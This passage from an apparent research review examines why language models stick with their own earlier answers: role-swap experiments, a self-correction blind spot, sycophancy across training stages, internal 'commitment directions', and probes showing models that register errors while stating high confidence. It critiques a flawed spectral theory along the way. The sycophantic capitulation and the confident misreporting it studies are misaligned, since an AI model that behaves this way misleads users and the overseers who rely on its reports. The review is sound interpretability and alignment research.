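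The swap is also imperfect. The model's own answer was in a three-message conversation, while the quoted answer and the note were together in a single user message. Both versions ended by asking whether the model wanted to keep or change "your answer", although in the quoted version the model had not given one in that conversation. That wording may have led the model to treat the quoted answer as its own, which would have hidden an effect of ownership.

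### Why the results differ

In Tsui's main test, nobody disputes the error, so the model has to interrupt its own reply, whereas in Ni's, a note proposes an answer and the user asks for a decision. The assistant label could make a model less likely to start checking but have little effect once it has to choose between two answers. The success of "Wait" fits this explanation, because the word prompts a check while the error stays in the model's own reply.

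But this cannot explain every result. Chen and colleagues asked for a check in every condition, and the models still seldom pointed out errors in their own reasoning. The models' final answers were often right, so the label may have affected what they reported more than how well they checked. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether a model keeps an answer when given advice, as Ni did, and found a difference when they changed the stated owner.

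Kumaran's test left the answer in the assistant's turn and changed only the description of its author. Khullar and colleagues found that placement mattered but such descriptions hardly did. Ni changed both placement and description and found no difference for correct answers. These three results would be compatible if the warning about unknown accuracy caused the effect in Kumaran's test, and if placement affects ratings of finished work more than it affects choices between answers. No experiment has tested both assumptions.

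The models, tasks and sources of text differ too. Blind spots varied widely in Tsui's tests, and on the trivial questions they were 18 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 83 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni tested only one model. Its thinking mode was off, but it was asked to explain its reasoning before answering, which may have allowed some of the checking that Tsui's models skipped. Tsui inserted errors, as did Chen and colleagues, while Ni repeated the model's own reasoning in both versions. If a model responds differently to text it generated, as the code ratings suggest, that could affect Ni's quoted version as well.

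### An experiment that could separate the causes

There is good evidence that many models without a reasoning mode are more likely to flag an error when it appears outside their own turn. In one model, a correct worked answer protected against bad advice just as well when the prompt attributed the answer to someone else. It is still unclear whether wrong answers are harder to correct because they carry the assistant's label.

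An open-weight model would allow a much cleaner test, since the experimenter controls every token. In some chat templates, including those of the Qwen models, the markers around each message differ only in the word that names the role. The experimenter could write a question, a worked answer and a request for a final answer as three messages, and change only the role of the worked answer from "assistant" to "user". That change would put three user messages in a row, which is unusual, so the experiment would also need a control with unrelated text in the middle message to measure the effect of that sequence.

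The final request could separately attribute the answer to the model, attribute it to another model, or not mention an author. Half of the worked answers should be correct and half wrong, and each should appear with and without later advice. Some should come from the model under test and others from a different model.

If the role label matters, the model should keep wrong answers more often when they are labeled "assistant", no matter who the prompt says wrote them. If the stated author matters, changing it should change the result even when the label stays the same. If only the presence of the text matters, all of these versions should give similar results, and only a control without the worked answer should differ. An effect that appears only with the model's own writing would suggest that the model recognizes it in some way.

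The experiment would need many more wrong first answers than Ni had. The likely range for how many corrections were lost when the answer was in the model's own turn was 49 points wide, and halving that range would take about four times as many questions.

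## Why next-token prediction favours agreement with earlier text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of existing text. Most documents are internally consistent, so this training could lead the model to agree with an earlier answer whether or not it treats that answer as its own.

### The training objective

For a document with tokens x₁, …, xₙ, pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to increase the sum

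log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and it does the same for every document in the collection. The average score is highest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Truth matters only as far as the documents are true.

Suppose 100 documents wrongly state that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and 95 go on to describe the events of that year while 5 correct the date. If the continuation is treated as a single choice between these two options, a model that assigns 95 percent probability to the events of 1859 gets an average log-probability of about −0.20, while one that assigns 95 percent to a correction gets −2.85. Pretraining therefore favours going along with the mistake, even if thousands of other documents give the right year.

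*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict the next words, a model has to predict what someone who believes this would write, even though the belief is false and rare.

A continuation can also fit a document by correcting its errors. In another of Andreas's examples, a GPT-3 model completed a story about Pat, who has never seen a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then wrote that this is incorrect and explained why. Many documents contain more than one voice, and a narrator or second speaker often corrects the first.

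### Inferring the author

A model can predict a document better if it can tell what kind of author is writing. Andreas argues that language models infer some of an author's beliefs and goals from the text so far, and that these inferences influence what the models write next.

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both, even where they conflict. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles the network produced, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent a B author and 36 percent only an author of the third type. A linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the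 network from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A statements 89 percent of the time. The network's statements were not consistent across articles, but within an article they largely matched the beliefs of one type of author.

Andreas also describes tests of larger models on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. About 38 percent of the models' answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, and 58 percent with one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt containing conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, fewer than 20 percent were truthful, although that prompt covered different questions. The professor prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the models may have followed it as an instruction. The conspiracy prompt is closer to a history of wrong assistant turns.

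*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly describes a chatbot as maintaining a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than choosing one in advance. Each message narrows the range, so after a wrong answer, the characters that remain likely are those who might have given it.

### One error as evidence of a careless author

Bayes' theorem shows how much a single error could matter. Suppose 90 percent of authors are careful and get 2 percent of their statements wrong, while 10 percent are careless and get half of them wrong. Before reading anything, a model should expect an error with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent. After one error, the probability that the author is careless is

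(0.1 × 0.5) / 0.068 ≈ 0.74,

and the probability that the next statement is also wrong is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.02, or about 37 percent.

| Text so far | Probability that the author is careless | Probability that the next statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6.8% |
| One error | 74% | 37% |
| Two errors | 99% | 49% |
| One error, then five correct statements | 9% | 6% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any mixture of reliable and unreliable authors. A model that predicts such authors well will make more mistakes after a mistake, including on unrelated subjects, even if it could answer every question correctly. This matches self-conditioning, and it also implies that a run of correct statements should reverse the effect.

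### From carelessness to a particular belief

The calculation does not explain why a model generates text that supports 1859 in particular. A careless author in this example is just as likely to get the next date wrong, and has no reason to invent a ceremony that fits the earlier mistake.

To continue a text accurately, the model has to predict what its author believes. Suppose 80 percent of the people who write 1859 believe it and would write it again, while the other 20 percent made a slip and would write 1869 next time. A model that predicts these people accurately will repeat 1859 80 percent of the time. If the next message asks about the opening ceremony, most of these people would describe one in 1859, so the model will tend to do the same.

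Nothing in a new conversation suggests that its author believes the year was 1859, so the same network can give the right year. This would explain why GPT-4 could reject most of its own false justifications in a separate session. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that snowballing happens because training teaches models to continue text consistently with its context. They also trace models' tendency to answer before explaining to ordinary English, in which people usually say "yes" or "no" first. They didn't test either explanation by changing how a model was trained.

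### Training on human text and generating from the model's own

During pretraining, the preceding tokens always come from the document, even where the model would have predicted something else. When the model generates text, more and more of the preceding tokens come from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training has not exposed the model to its own mistakes.

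Author inference and exposure bias lead to different expectations, though both effects could occur in the same reply. If a model has learned from human documents how people continue after an error, it should continue fluently and consistently. If its own errors look unlike anything in those documents, it has had little training on what comes next, and its output may get worse.

A common argument is that errors must therefore accumulate. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, a text of n tokens has no errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000.

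The argument is stronger if the first error makes every later token wrong. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong tokens is then about εn²/2, instead of εn when errors are independent. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 5 wrong tokens instead of 0.1.

Both versions assume that the model never repairs an error. Suppose instead that a correct text goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a text that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. In the long run, the share of steps at which the text is wrong settles at

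ε / (ε + r).

If ε is 1 percent and r is 20 percent, this is about 5 percent no matter how long the text gets, but if r is zero, it approaches 100 percent as the text gets longer. The argument also counts every unexpected token as an error, although many unusual words are harmless.

Whether mistakes accumulate therefore depends largely on how often a model corrects itself (r), which training can change. The blind spot Tsui measured suggests that r was low for models without a reasoning mode when the error was in their own unfinished reply. It was much higher for reasoning models.

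### Demonstrations and rewards

Developers turn a pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's messages in example conversations. The objective is still next-token prediction, so the model learns to correct itself only if the examples contain corrections.

Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However", "Hold on", "But" and "No", in several fine-tuning datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The difference in actual corrections may be smaller, because reasoning texts are much longer and "But" and "No" have many other uses. When Tsui tested models on school-level word problems, they used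 179.5 percent more of these words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn.

Example conversations may also teach a model that one speaker writes all the assistant turns. If the assistant rarely contradicts itself in those examples, the model will probably predict that it won't in a new conversation either.

Reinforcement learning uses a different objective. The model generates whole replies x, a program or another model gives each a reward R(x), and training increases the average reward:

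Σ p(x) R(x).

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text that includes its own mistakes, which reduces exposure bias. If the reward depends on the final answer, a reply that corrects an earlier mistake scores better than one that defends it. A reward based on people's preferences may not favour the correction, because readers may prefer a confident reply or one that agrees with them.

### How the pull of an earlier answer develops

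If pretraining alone were enough to make models agree with earlier assistant turns, base models should already do so. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from 30 open lineages. Of these checkpoints, 504 were from pretraining.

Like Huang and Zhang, Huang and Cai insert a verdict on a moral question as the assistant's answer. One question is whether it was wrong or acceptable to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user then makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again and asks for a final verdict. Huang and Cai run every question with both verdicts, so a model that ignored the inserted answer would contradict it half the time on average.

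At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B contradicted the inserted verdict 46 percent of the time, so inserting "wrong" instead of "acceptable" raised the probability of "wrong" by only 8 percentage points (1 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.08). The next stage, mid-training, included instruction data. Within 4,000 training steps, the model contradicted the inserted verdict only 22 percent of the time, and the same change raised the probability of "wrong" by 56 points.

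This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the likelihood argument, because the network had already trained on trillions of tokens, yet the earlier answer had almost no influence. The test format was probably not the only problem, because a user's opinion in a single message already changed the probability of a verdict by about 66 percentage points. Perhaps ordinary text had not taught the model that two lines labelled "Assistant" come from one speaker with stable views. Huang and Cai caution that several things change together between stages, so their results don't show which ingredient caused the increase.

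Later training can reverse consistency pressure, so it is not an unavoidable result of pretraining. The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3 7B share a base model and a first round of fine-tuning. When the user asked only for a final answer, inserting a verdict made the finished Instruct model less likely to give that verdict and the finished Think model more likely to give it. The researchers tested the Think model with an empty reasoning block, so it could not reason first.

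Huang and Cai also measured how readily models gave up the inserted verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion. Most lineages already did this before post-training, and the median change from base to finished model was 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others. Post-training had more effect on which questions a model gave way on. For example, Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model share the base model Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut question, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes-3 and only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's model.

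Models that had only reinforcement learning after pretraining stayed closer to their base models in how they responded to pressure. Huang and Cai used a base model's behaviour under pressure to predict which questions the finished model would give in on. For five reinforcement-learning-only versions of OLMo-3 7B, this removed 33 to 94 percent of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the base model's answers without pressure. For the Instruct and Think versions, it removed 9 and 4 percent.

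### Base models under pushback

A user's message is also earlier text, so the likelihood argument applies to false claims by the user as well. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and varied who made it. Every base model shifted towards such claims, and a professor had more influence than an unreliable source. The ranking was the same after post-training. This fits author inference well, since base models take a source's reliability into account without any training as assistants.

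The effect was different when the user objected without offering an alternative. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." after a correct answer, base models largely kept the answer, while every post-trained model dropped it more often than its base did. Yao and colleagues compared questions on which the models were equally certain, so confidence alone doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that pretraining makes models defer to claims, while post-training makes them give in during conversation.

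Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found the opposite pattern for capitulation. They asked three model families questions about mathematics and medicine, disputed the answers, and measured how often the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
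| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |

Here the base models gave up correct answers most often. The type of objection may explain much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly strong rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. A base model that defers to claims in the prompt would likely follow these rebuttals, but "Are you sure?" contains no claim to follow. Huang and Cai likewise found that, in OLMo-3 7B, "Are you sure?" added almost nothing to the effect of a neutral remark, whereas a stated opinion changed many verdicts.

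The studies also measured capitulation differently. Yang and colleagues had the models write free replies, removed incoherent ones and used another model to grade the rest, while Yao and colleagues mainly used the probabilities the models assigned to the options. The rates in the table also include answers that would have changed without a rebuttal, which is probably more common in base models because their answers are less stable. So the two studies don't settle whether base models capitulate more or less than assistants, but both show that preference training isn't the only cause of capitulation.

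### Comparison with the role-swap results

If models predict text in this way, any text that appears reliable should influence the next answer. Text by the same author should influence it more, because it also shows what that author believes.

Several role-swap results fit this explanation. In Ni's experiment, a correct worked answer protected the model against bad advice even when the prompt attributed the answer to another participant, so text could influence the model without being its own. The extra influence expected from the model's own turn appeared only for wrong answers, where it could be due to chance.

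Tsui's blind spot fits this explanation better. When a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, a different speaker replies, and in many documents that speaker would correct the error. When the sentence is in the assistant's unfinished reply, the same speaker continues, and people seldom contradict themselves in the middle of an answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma no longer favoured a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model of unknown accuracy. Saying that the accuracy was unknown may have removed a reason to trust the answer, and attributing it to another model may have removed a reason to stay consistent with it.

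Tests by Khullar and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code barely changed its ratings, even though this directly identifies the author. Role markers may have more effect because they accompany every message in fine-tuning, while explicit statements of authorship are rare, but no one seems to have tested this.

Chen and colleagues also found mixed results. A model that gives more weight to reliable sources should reject false sums from a calculator less often than false sums from a user. Llama-3.3-70B did, but GPT-4o rejected both about equally often.

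Author inference is hard to test partly because it can fit many results, depending on which cues a model is assumed to treat as signs of authorship or reliability. A more demanding test would put an unrelated mistake in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and then ask the model a new question. If the model infers how careful each speaker is, a mistake in the assistant's turn should cause more errors in the next answer than one in the user's message.

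## How an earlier answer is carried inside the network

Author inference describes what a model should predict after a mistake, but not how the network carries that mistake into later answers. Armstrong looked for this mechanism in the activations of 22 open-weight models.

### One inserted word, two questions

Armstrong chose 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category. Pairing the six questions about each item in both orders gives 30 pairs per item, or 3,600 in total. In the main version, Armstrong used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

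A pair's coupling is the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question after an inserted "Yes" to the first, minus the log-odds after an inserted "No". Suppose the log-odds for "Is chess physically demanding?" are 0.4 (a 60 percent probability of "Yes") after an inserted "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" and −0.8 (31 percent) after an inserted "No". The coupling is then 1.2. The same coupling changes the probability much less when the model is nearly certain. Between log-odds of 6.0 and 7.2, the probability rises only from 99.8 to 99.9 percent.

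In 21 of the 22 models, switching the inserted answer changed the probability of answering "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the average change was 71 points.

### The commitment direction

At the inserted answer, each layer l has a list of activations, h. Armstrong subtracts the list for "No" from the list for "Yes":

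d(l) = h(l, Yes) − h(l, No).

The result is the question's commitment direction. The conversation up to that point contains only the first question, so the direction can't depend on which question comes next.

With three activations instead of thousands, the lists might be (2, 1, 0) for "Yes" and (0, 1, 1) for "No", which gives the direction (2, 0, −1). The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If another question has the direction (1, 2, 0), its cosine similarity with the first is 2 / (√5 × √5) = 0.4. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

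Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. Armstrong chose the best layer using half of the items and tested the prediction on the other half, where the rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.85 across models. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for the similarity of the questions' text and of the network's states before each answer, so similar wording alone did not explain it. The correlation was generally higher in larger models, and close to zero in most of the networks with random weights.

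### Removing one shared direction

Averaging the directions of many questions gives a single direction that all topics share. To test whether the coupling depends on this direction, Armstrong replaced the activations' component along it with the component's average in ordinary text. For example, if the component is 5 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", and the average is 2, it becomes 2 in both conversations and no longer distinguishes them.

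Doing this across a range of layers left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model, even when Armstrong grouped the questions by how confident the model was. Removing a random direction left 75 to 106 percent of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, which were post-trained as assistants.

This is stronger evidence than a linear probe provides, because it shows that the network uses the information. But the edit applied to every token, including those of the second question, where the model computes its next "Yes" or "No". When Armstrong edited only the inserted answer, at a single layer, between 16 and 88 percent of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models. One reason is that information about the answer had already reached later tokens by that layer. The shared direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no, so it doesn't represent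 only past answers.

The answer reaches later tokens through attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution and copied the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, this reproduced all of the coupling or more, since some of the remaining heads had the opposite effect. It reproduced 41 to 79 percent of the coupling in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28 to 40 percent in those with 70 to 72 billion. Larger models therefore spread the effect over more heads, and a small set of heads found in a small model may not explain the effect in a large one.

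### When "Yes" makes the next "Yes" less likely

An earlier answer can push the next one in the opposite direction. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the question pairs had a positive coupling. In most of the other pairs, answering "Yes" to the first question made "Yes" to the second less likely than answering "No" did.

Some pairs of questions should have a negative coupling, because someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Other pairs usually have the same answer, such as whether most politicians are honest and whether they are trustworthy. The meaning of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain why only 12 percent of pairs had a positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

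Armstrong also added a fixed amount of the shared direction to the activations in the "No" conversation. A question responds positively if this makes "Yes" more likely, and negatively if it makes "Yes" less likely. The table compares base models with the instruction-tuned models built on them.

| Instruction-tuned model | Pairs with positive coupling, base | Pairs with positive coupling, tuned | Questions responding negatively, base | Questions responding negatively, tuned |
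|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% | 12% | 0% | 96% |

The last two models share a base model, so the large difference between them must come from their later training. The comparison covers only three base models, and in some models the share of negative responses varied considerably between sets of items.

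The coupling depended on how the answer to the second question changed with the shared direction in 19 of the 20 models with this measurement, while the size of the first answer's effect on activations along that direction did not predict it. The sign of the effect therefore depends mainly on the current question.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) suggests, without claiming definitive proof, that models imitate their earlier turns through induction heads, which find an earlier pattern and repeat what followed it. Such copying could explain why a model repeats an answer, but not the negative couplings, where an earlier "Yes" would favour "No".

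In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the usual sign of the coupling. When the prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12 to 81 percent. The ten heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt now counteracted it. Armstrong compared the two prompts in five other models, where the changes were smaller and mostly the same heads remained important.

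Author inference does not obviously predict such a reversal, because a survey respondent should be about as consistent as an assistant. A model can evidently register its earlier answer without tending to agree with it. A small average coupling can therefore hide strong effects in both directions, and an effect measured under one system prompt may have the opposite sign under another.

### Side effects of removal

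Removing the shared direction can damage other abilities. Armstrong measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by at most 15 percent in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 44 to 86 percent in three others. In Gemma-2-27B, it rose to 15 times its original value, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by 23 percentage points.

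Most of this damage came from editing the first token of the prompt. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token regardless of its content, and its activations can be extremely large. When Armstrong left the first token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 percent in 18 models and by 10 percent in Gemma-2-27B. At most 14 percent of the coupling remained.

Even then, the edit changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Sixteen models kept at least 90 percent of their answers, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78 percent, Qwen3-4B 66 percent and Qwen3-1.7B 60 percent. Armstrong advises against deploying the edit without testing it on the intended task. Armstrong did not measure its effect on tasks that require consistency between turns, where a model that no longer takes its earlier answers into account could contradict itself more often.

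### From one-word answers to conversations

Each first answer in this experiment was a single inserted word, and every question had only two possible answers. In about two thirds of the test pairs from instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99 percent certain of its second answer when asked the second question alone. A large coupling could therefore leave the second answer unchanged.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes the same difficulty in a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model was more than 99 percent certain in over half of the measurements. Kang also had the model answer with the letters A and B, then swapped what they stood for. For one pair, the difference between the two question orders in how often the two answers disagreed was −56 percentage points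 before the swap and +92 after it. Armstrong replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False" in six models and could still predict the coupling from the directions, but did not use arbitrary labels such as A and B.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, studied longer replies that Qwen3-8B had written itself while a user revealed a task in pieces. Where the model favoured its own earlier wrong answer, masking the passages in which it had committed to an answer shifted its preference towards the correct one. Replacing the earlier replies with neutral text also brought its predictions closer to those it made when given the whole task at once. Text that a model wrote itself can therefore causally affect its later answers too, although these tests don't show whether the effect works through a single direction.

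Neither Armstrong nor Lin and colleagues compared these effects with those of the same words in a user's message. Measuring the commitment direction in both assistant and user messages would show whether the network represents its own answer differently from someone else's. If the directions and their effects were the same, it would probably matter little who gave such short answers.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

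Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain mathematically why models correct errors in a user's message more readily than in their own turn. They assume that the network has a state hₜ after each token, which equals the previous state plus an update. A matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in one state affects the next. Over T tokens, the combined effect is

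F = J_T × … × J₂ × J₁.

The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it determines whether a disturbance eventually grows or fades when F is applied repeatedly. If F were a single number, 1.1, applying it 20 times would multiply an error by 6.7, while 0.9 would shrink it to 12 percent of its original size.

Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its relative effect on the state, κ, satisfies

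κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The derivation has serious problems, starting with the network structure it assumes. A transformer's residual stream runs from layer to layer at each token, as in Armstrong's analysis, not from one token to the next. Attention can also draw on many earlier positions at once.

The spectral radius also describes the effect of applying the same matrix many times, but F acts only once over the T tokens. A matrix that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.4y) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the error (0, 1) into (10, 0.4). A spectral radius below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that an error shrinks during a reply.

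The proof also needs to include a reason why the speaker matters. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an internal error as a disturbance to the state and an external one as a fixed token in the prompt. But both errors were tokens in the prompt in Tsui's experiments, so this distinction assumes the difference that the theory is supposed to explain. The fading of an error's effect also doesn't imply that a model can detect the error, since a faint trace could be harder to detect.

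The threshold in the condition for "Wait" is positive only when ρ is below 1, where under the theory there is no blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95 in their example, although they report 1.22 and 1.31 for the two language models with a large blind spot. In the proof, they also derive that κ must be less than the threshold, then conclude that it must be greater.

The reported tests do not give the theory reliable support. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5 percent across four language models, but their results for the individual models are 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 percent, which average about 36. Tsui reports the same 64.5 percent average for 14 other models. Petrova and Vejsiu's result after adding "Wait" is 6.9 percent, which is also what you get by applying Tsui's 89.3 percent reduction to 64.5, so it may not be an independent measurement.

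They also report that predicted and measured blind spots differed by only about 3 percentage points, but this agreement comes from fitting a line to the data. The theorem predicts whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is. The models with a large blind spot had supervised fine-tuning and those with a small one had reinforcement learning, so any quantity that differs between the two groups could produce a similar fit.

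## Internal signs that a model registers an error it continues

GPT-4 could often reject its own false justifications when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new session. This does not show whether anything in the network marked those claims as false while the model was writing them. Several studies from 2026 look for such a sign in the activations of open models, mostly with linear probes.

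### Training and scoring an error probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had nine models solve mathematics problems step by step. They labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and recorded the activations h at the solution's last token. Their probe turns a weighted sum of these activations into a probability of error:

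p(error | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training on 100 problems sets the weights w and the constant b, and the probe then scores solutions to new problems. Because the labels cover only the final answer, the probe doesn't learn which step went wrong.

The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong solution scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

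A probe can get a high AUROC without detecting any error. Wrong solutions may look different, for example because they are unfinished, so researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Wrong solutions also tend to come from harder problems, so a probe that only recognises hard problems will still score well. To rule this out, researchers need to test whether the probe separates right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They can also compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, which may already contain the same information.

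### High error scores and confident answers

For Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the average was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In one problem, the model had to calculate how much milk a farmer collects in a week if 52 cows each give 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence as 5, while the probe put the probability of error at 0.93.

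In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the 100 problems and tests on the rest, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 depending on the model. The researchers also used these tests to choose the best layer, which can inflate the scores. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems. A probe trained on mathematics was barely better than chance on science questions.

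Qwen2.5-3B's output probabilities were less informative than the probe. The probability of the whole solution gave an AUROC of 0.68, and the model's probability that its answer was true gave 0.72.

The text comparison covers only the first step of each solution, where the probe reached 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows. But a high score before any mistake appears in the text cannot be a response to that mistake, and may reflect a difficult problem or an approach likely to fail.

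Comparing solutions to the same problem gives a much weaker result. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and its correct ones 0.28, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. Much of the 0.95 therefore probably comes from differences between problems.

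### Failed attempts at repair

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve answers. When they subtracted the probe's direction from the activations during generation, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. They also generated 12 solutions per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave the correct answer on 62 percent of problems, compared with 75 percent for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct on 88 percent of problems. Asking the model to revise its solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when the answer was wrong raised it by 1.

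The last test blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal mixture reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65 percent to zero because the text became incoherent.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but most of these tests cannot establish that. Using the signal to choose between solutions or to ask for a revision doesn't change the activations, so those tests measure whether the signal is useful to a developer. Blending activations damaged the network too much to show what it normally uses. Subtracting the error direction is closer to a causal test, but accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure, because if the network did use the signal to start corrections, removing it would make corrections rarer and wouldn't fix the arithmetic.

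### Errors planted in an earlier turn

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four dependent steps. They inserted assistant turns in which they had replaced an intermediate answer with a wrong one, for instance by adding one or multiplying by ten. Each conversation used for the main probe had a clean counterpart that differed only in the first answer.

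Across four models, one of them also tested in thinking mode, the probe separated corrupted from clean conversations with an AUROC above 0.98. Measures of uncertainty in the output probabilities reached at most 0.69. Without thinking mode, the four models never expressed doubt in their replies.

Part of the probe's success may come from the text. In Qwen2.5-3B, the averaged activations gave an AUROC of about 0.91 before the first layer, where they contain only information about which tokens are in the prompt. Goel and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a text classifier. They got better evidence by training the probe on four types of error and testing it on the fifth. When the fifth type was off-by-one answers, which are hard to spot from the text, the probe still reached 0.92 to 0.99.

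The same probe could not predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. This test counted a failure only if the model answered correctly in the clean conversation and wrongly in the corrupted one.

This doesn't show that the network doesn't use the signal. A probe trained to recognise corrupted conversations gives almost all of them a high score, which leaves little variation for predicting the outcome. The models also solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, so most of the conversations that didn't count as failures involved problems the model couldn't solve anyway.

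With thinking mode on, detection in Qwen3-4B stayed at 0.99, but accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 28 to 1 percent. The replies averaged only 90 tokens, so a length limit may have cut off the reasoning.

Goel and colleagues also had models regenerate the preceding step when the probe detected an error. This removed the planted value, and the share of cases in which the probe detected an error fell from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent. Accuracy barely improved. In 65 conversations with Qwen2.5-3B, regeneration corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. Because the new step could also be wrong, and because regeneration changed the text as well as the internal signal, Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal is decodable.

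### Decodable and used information

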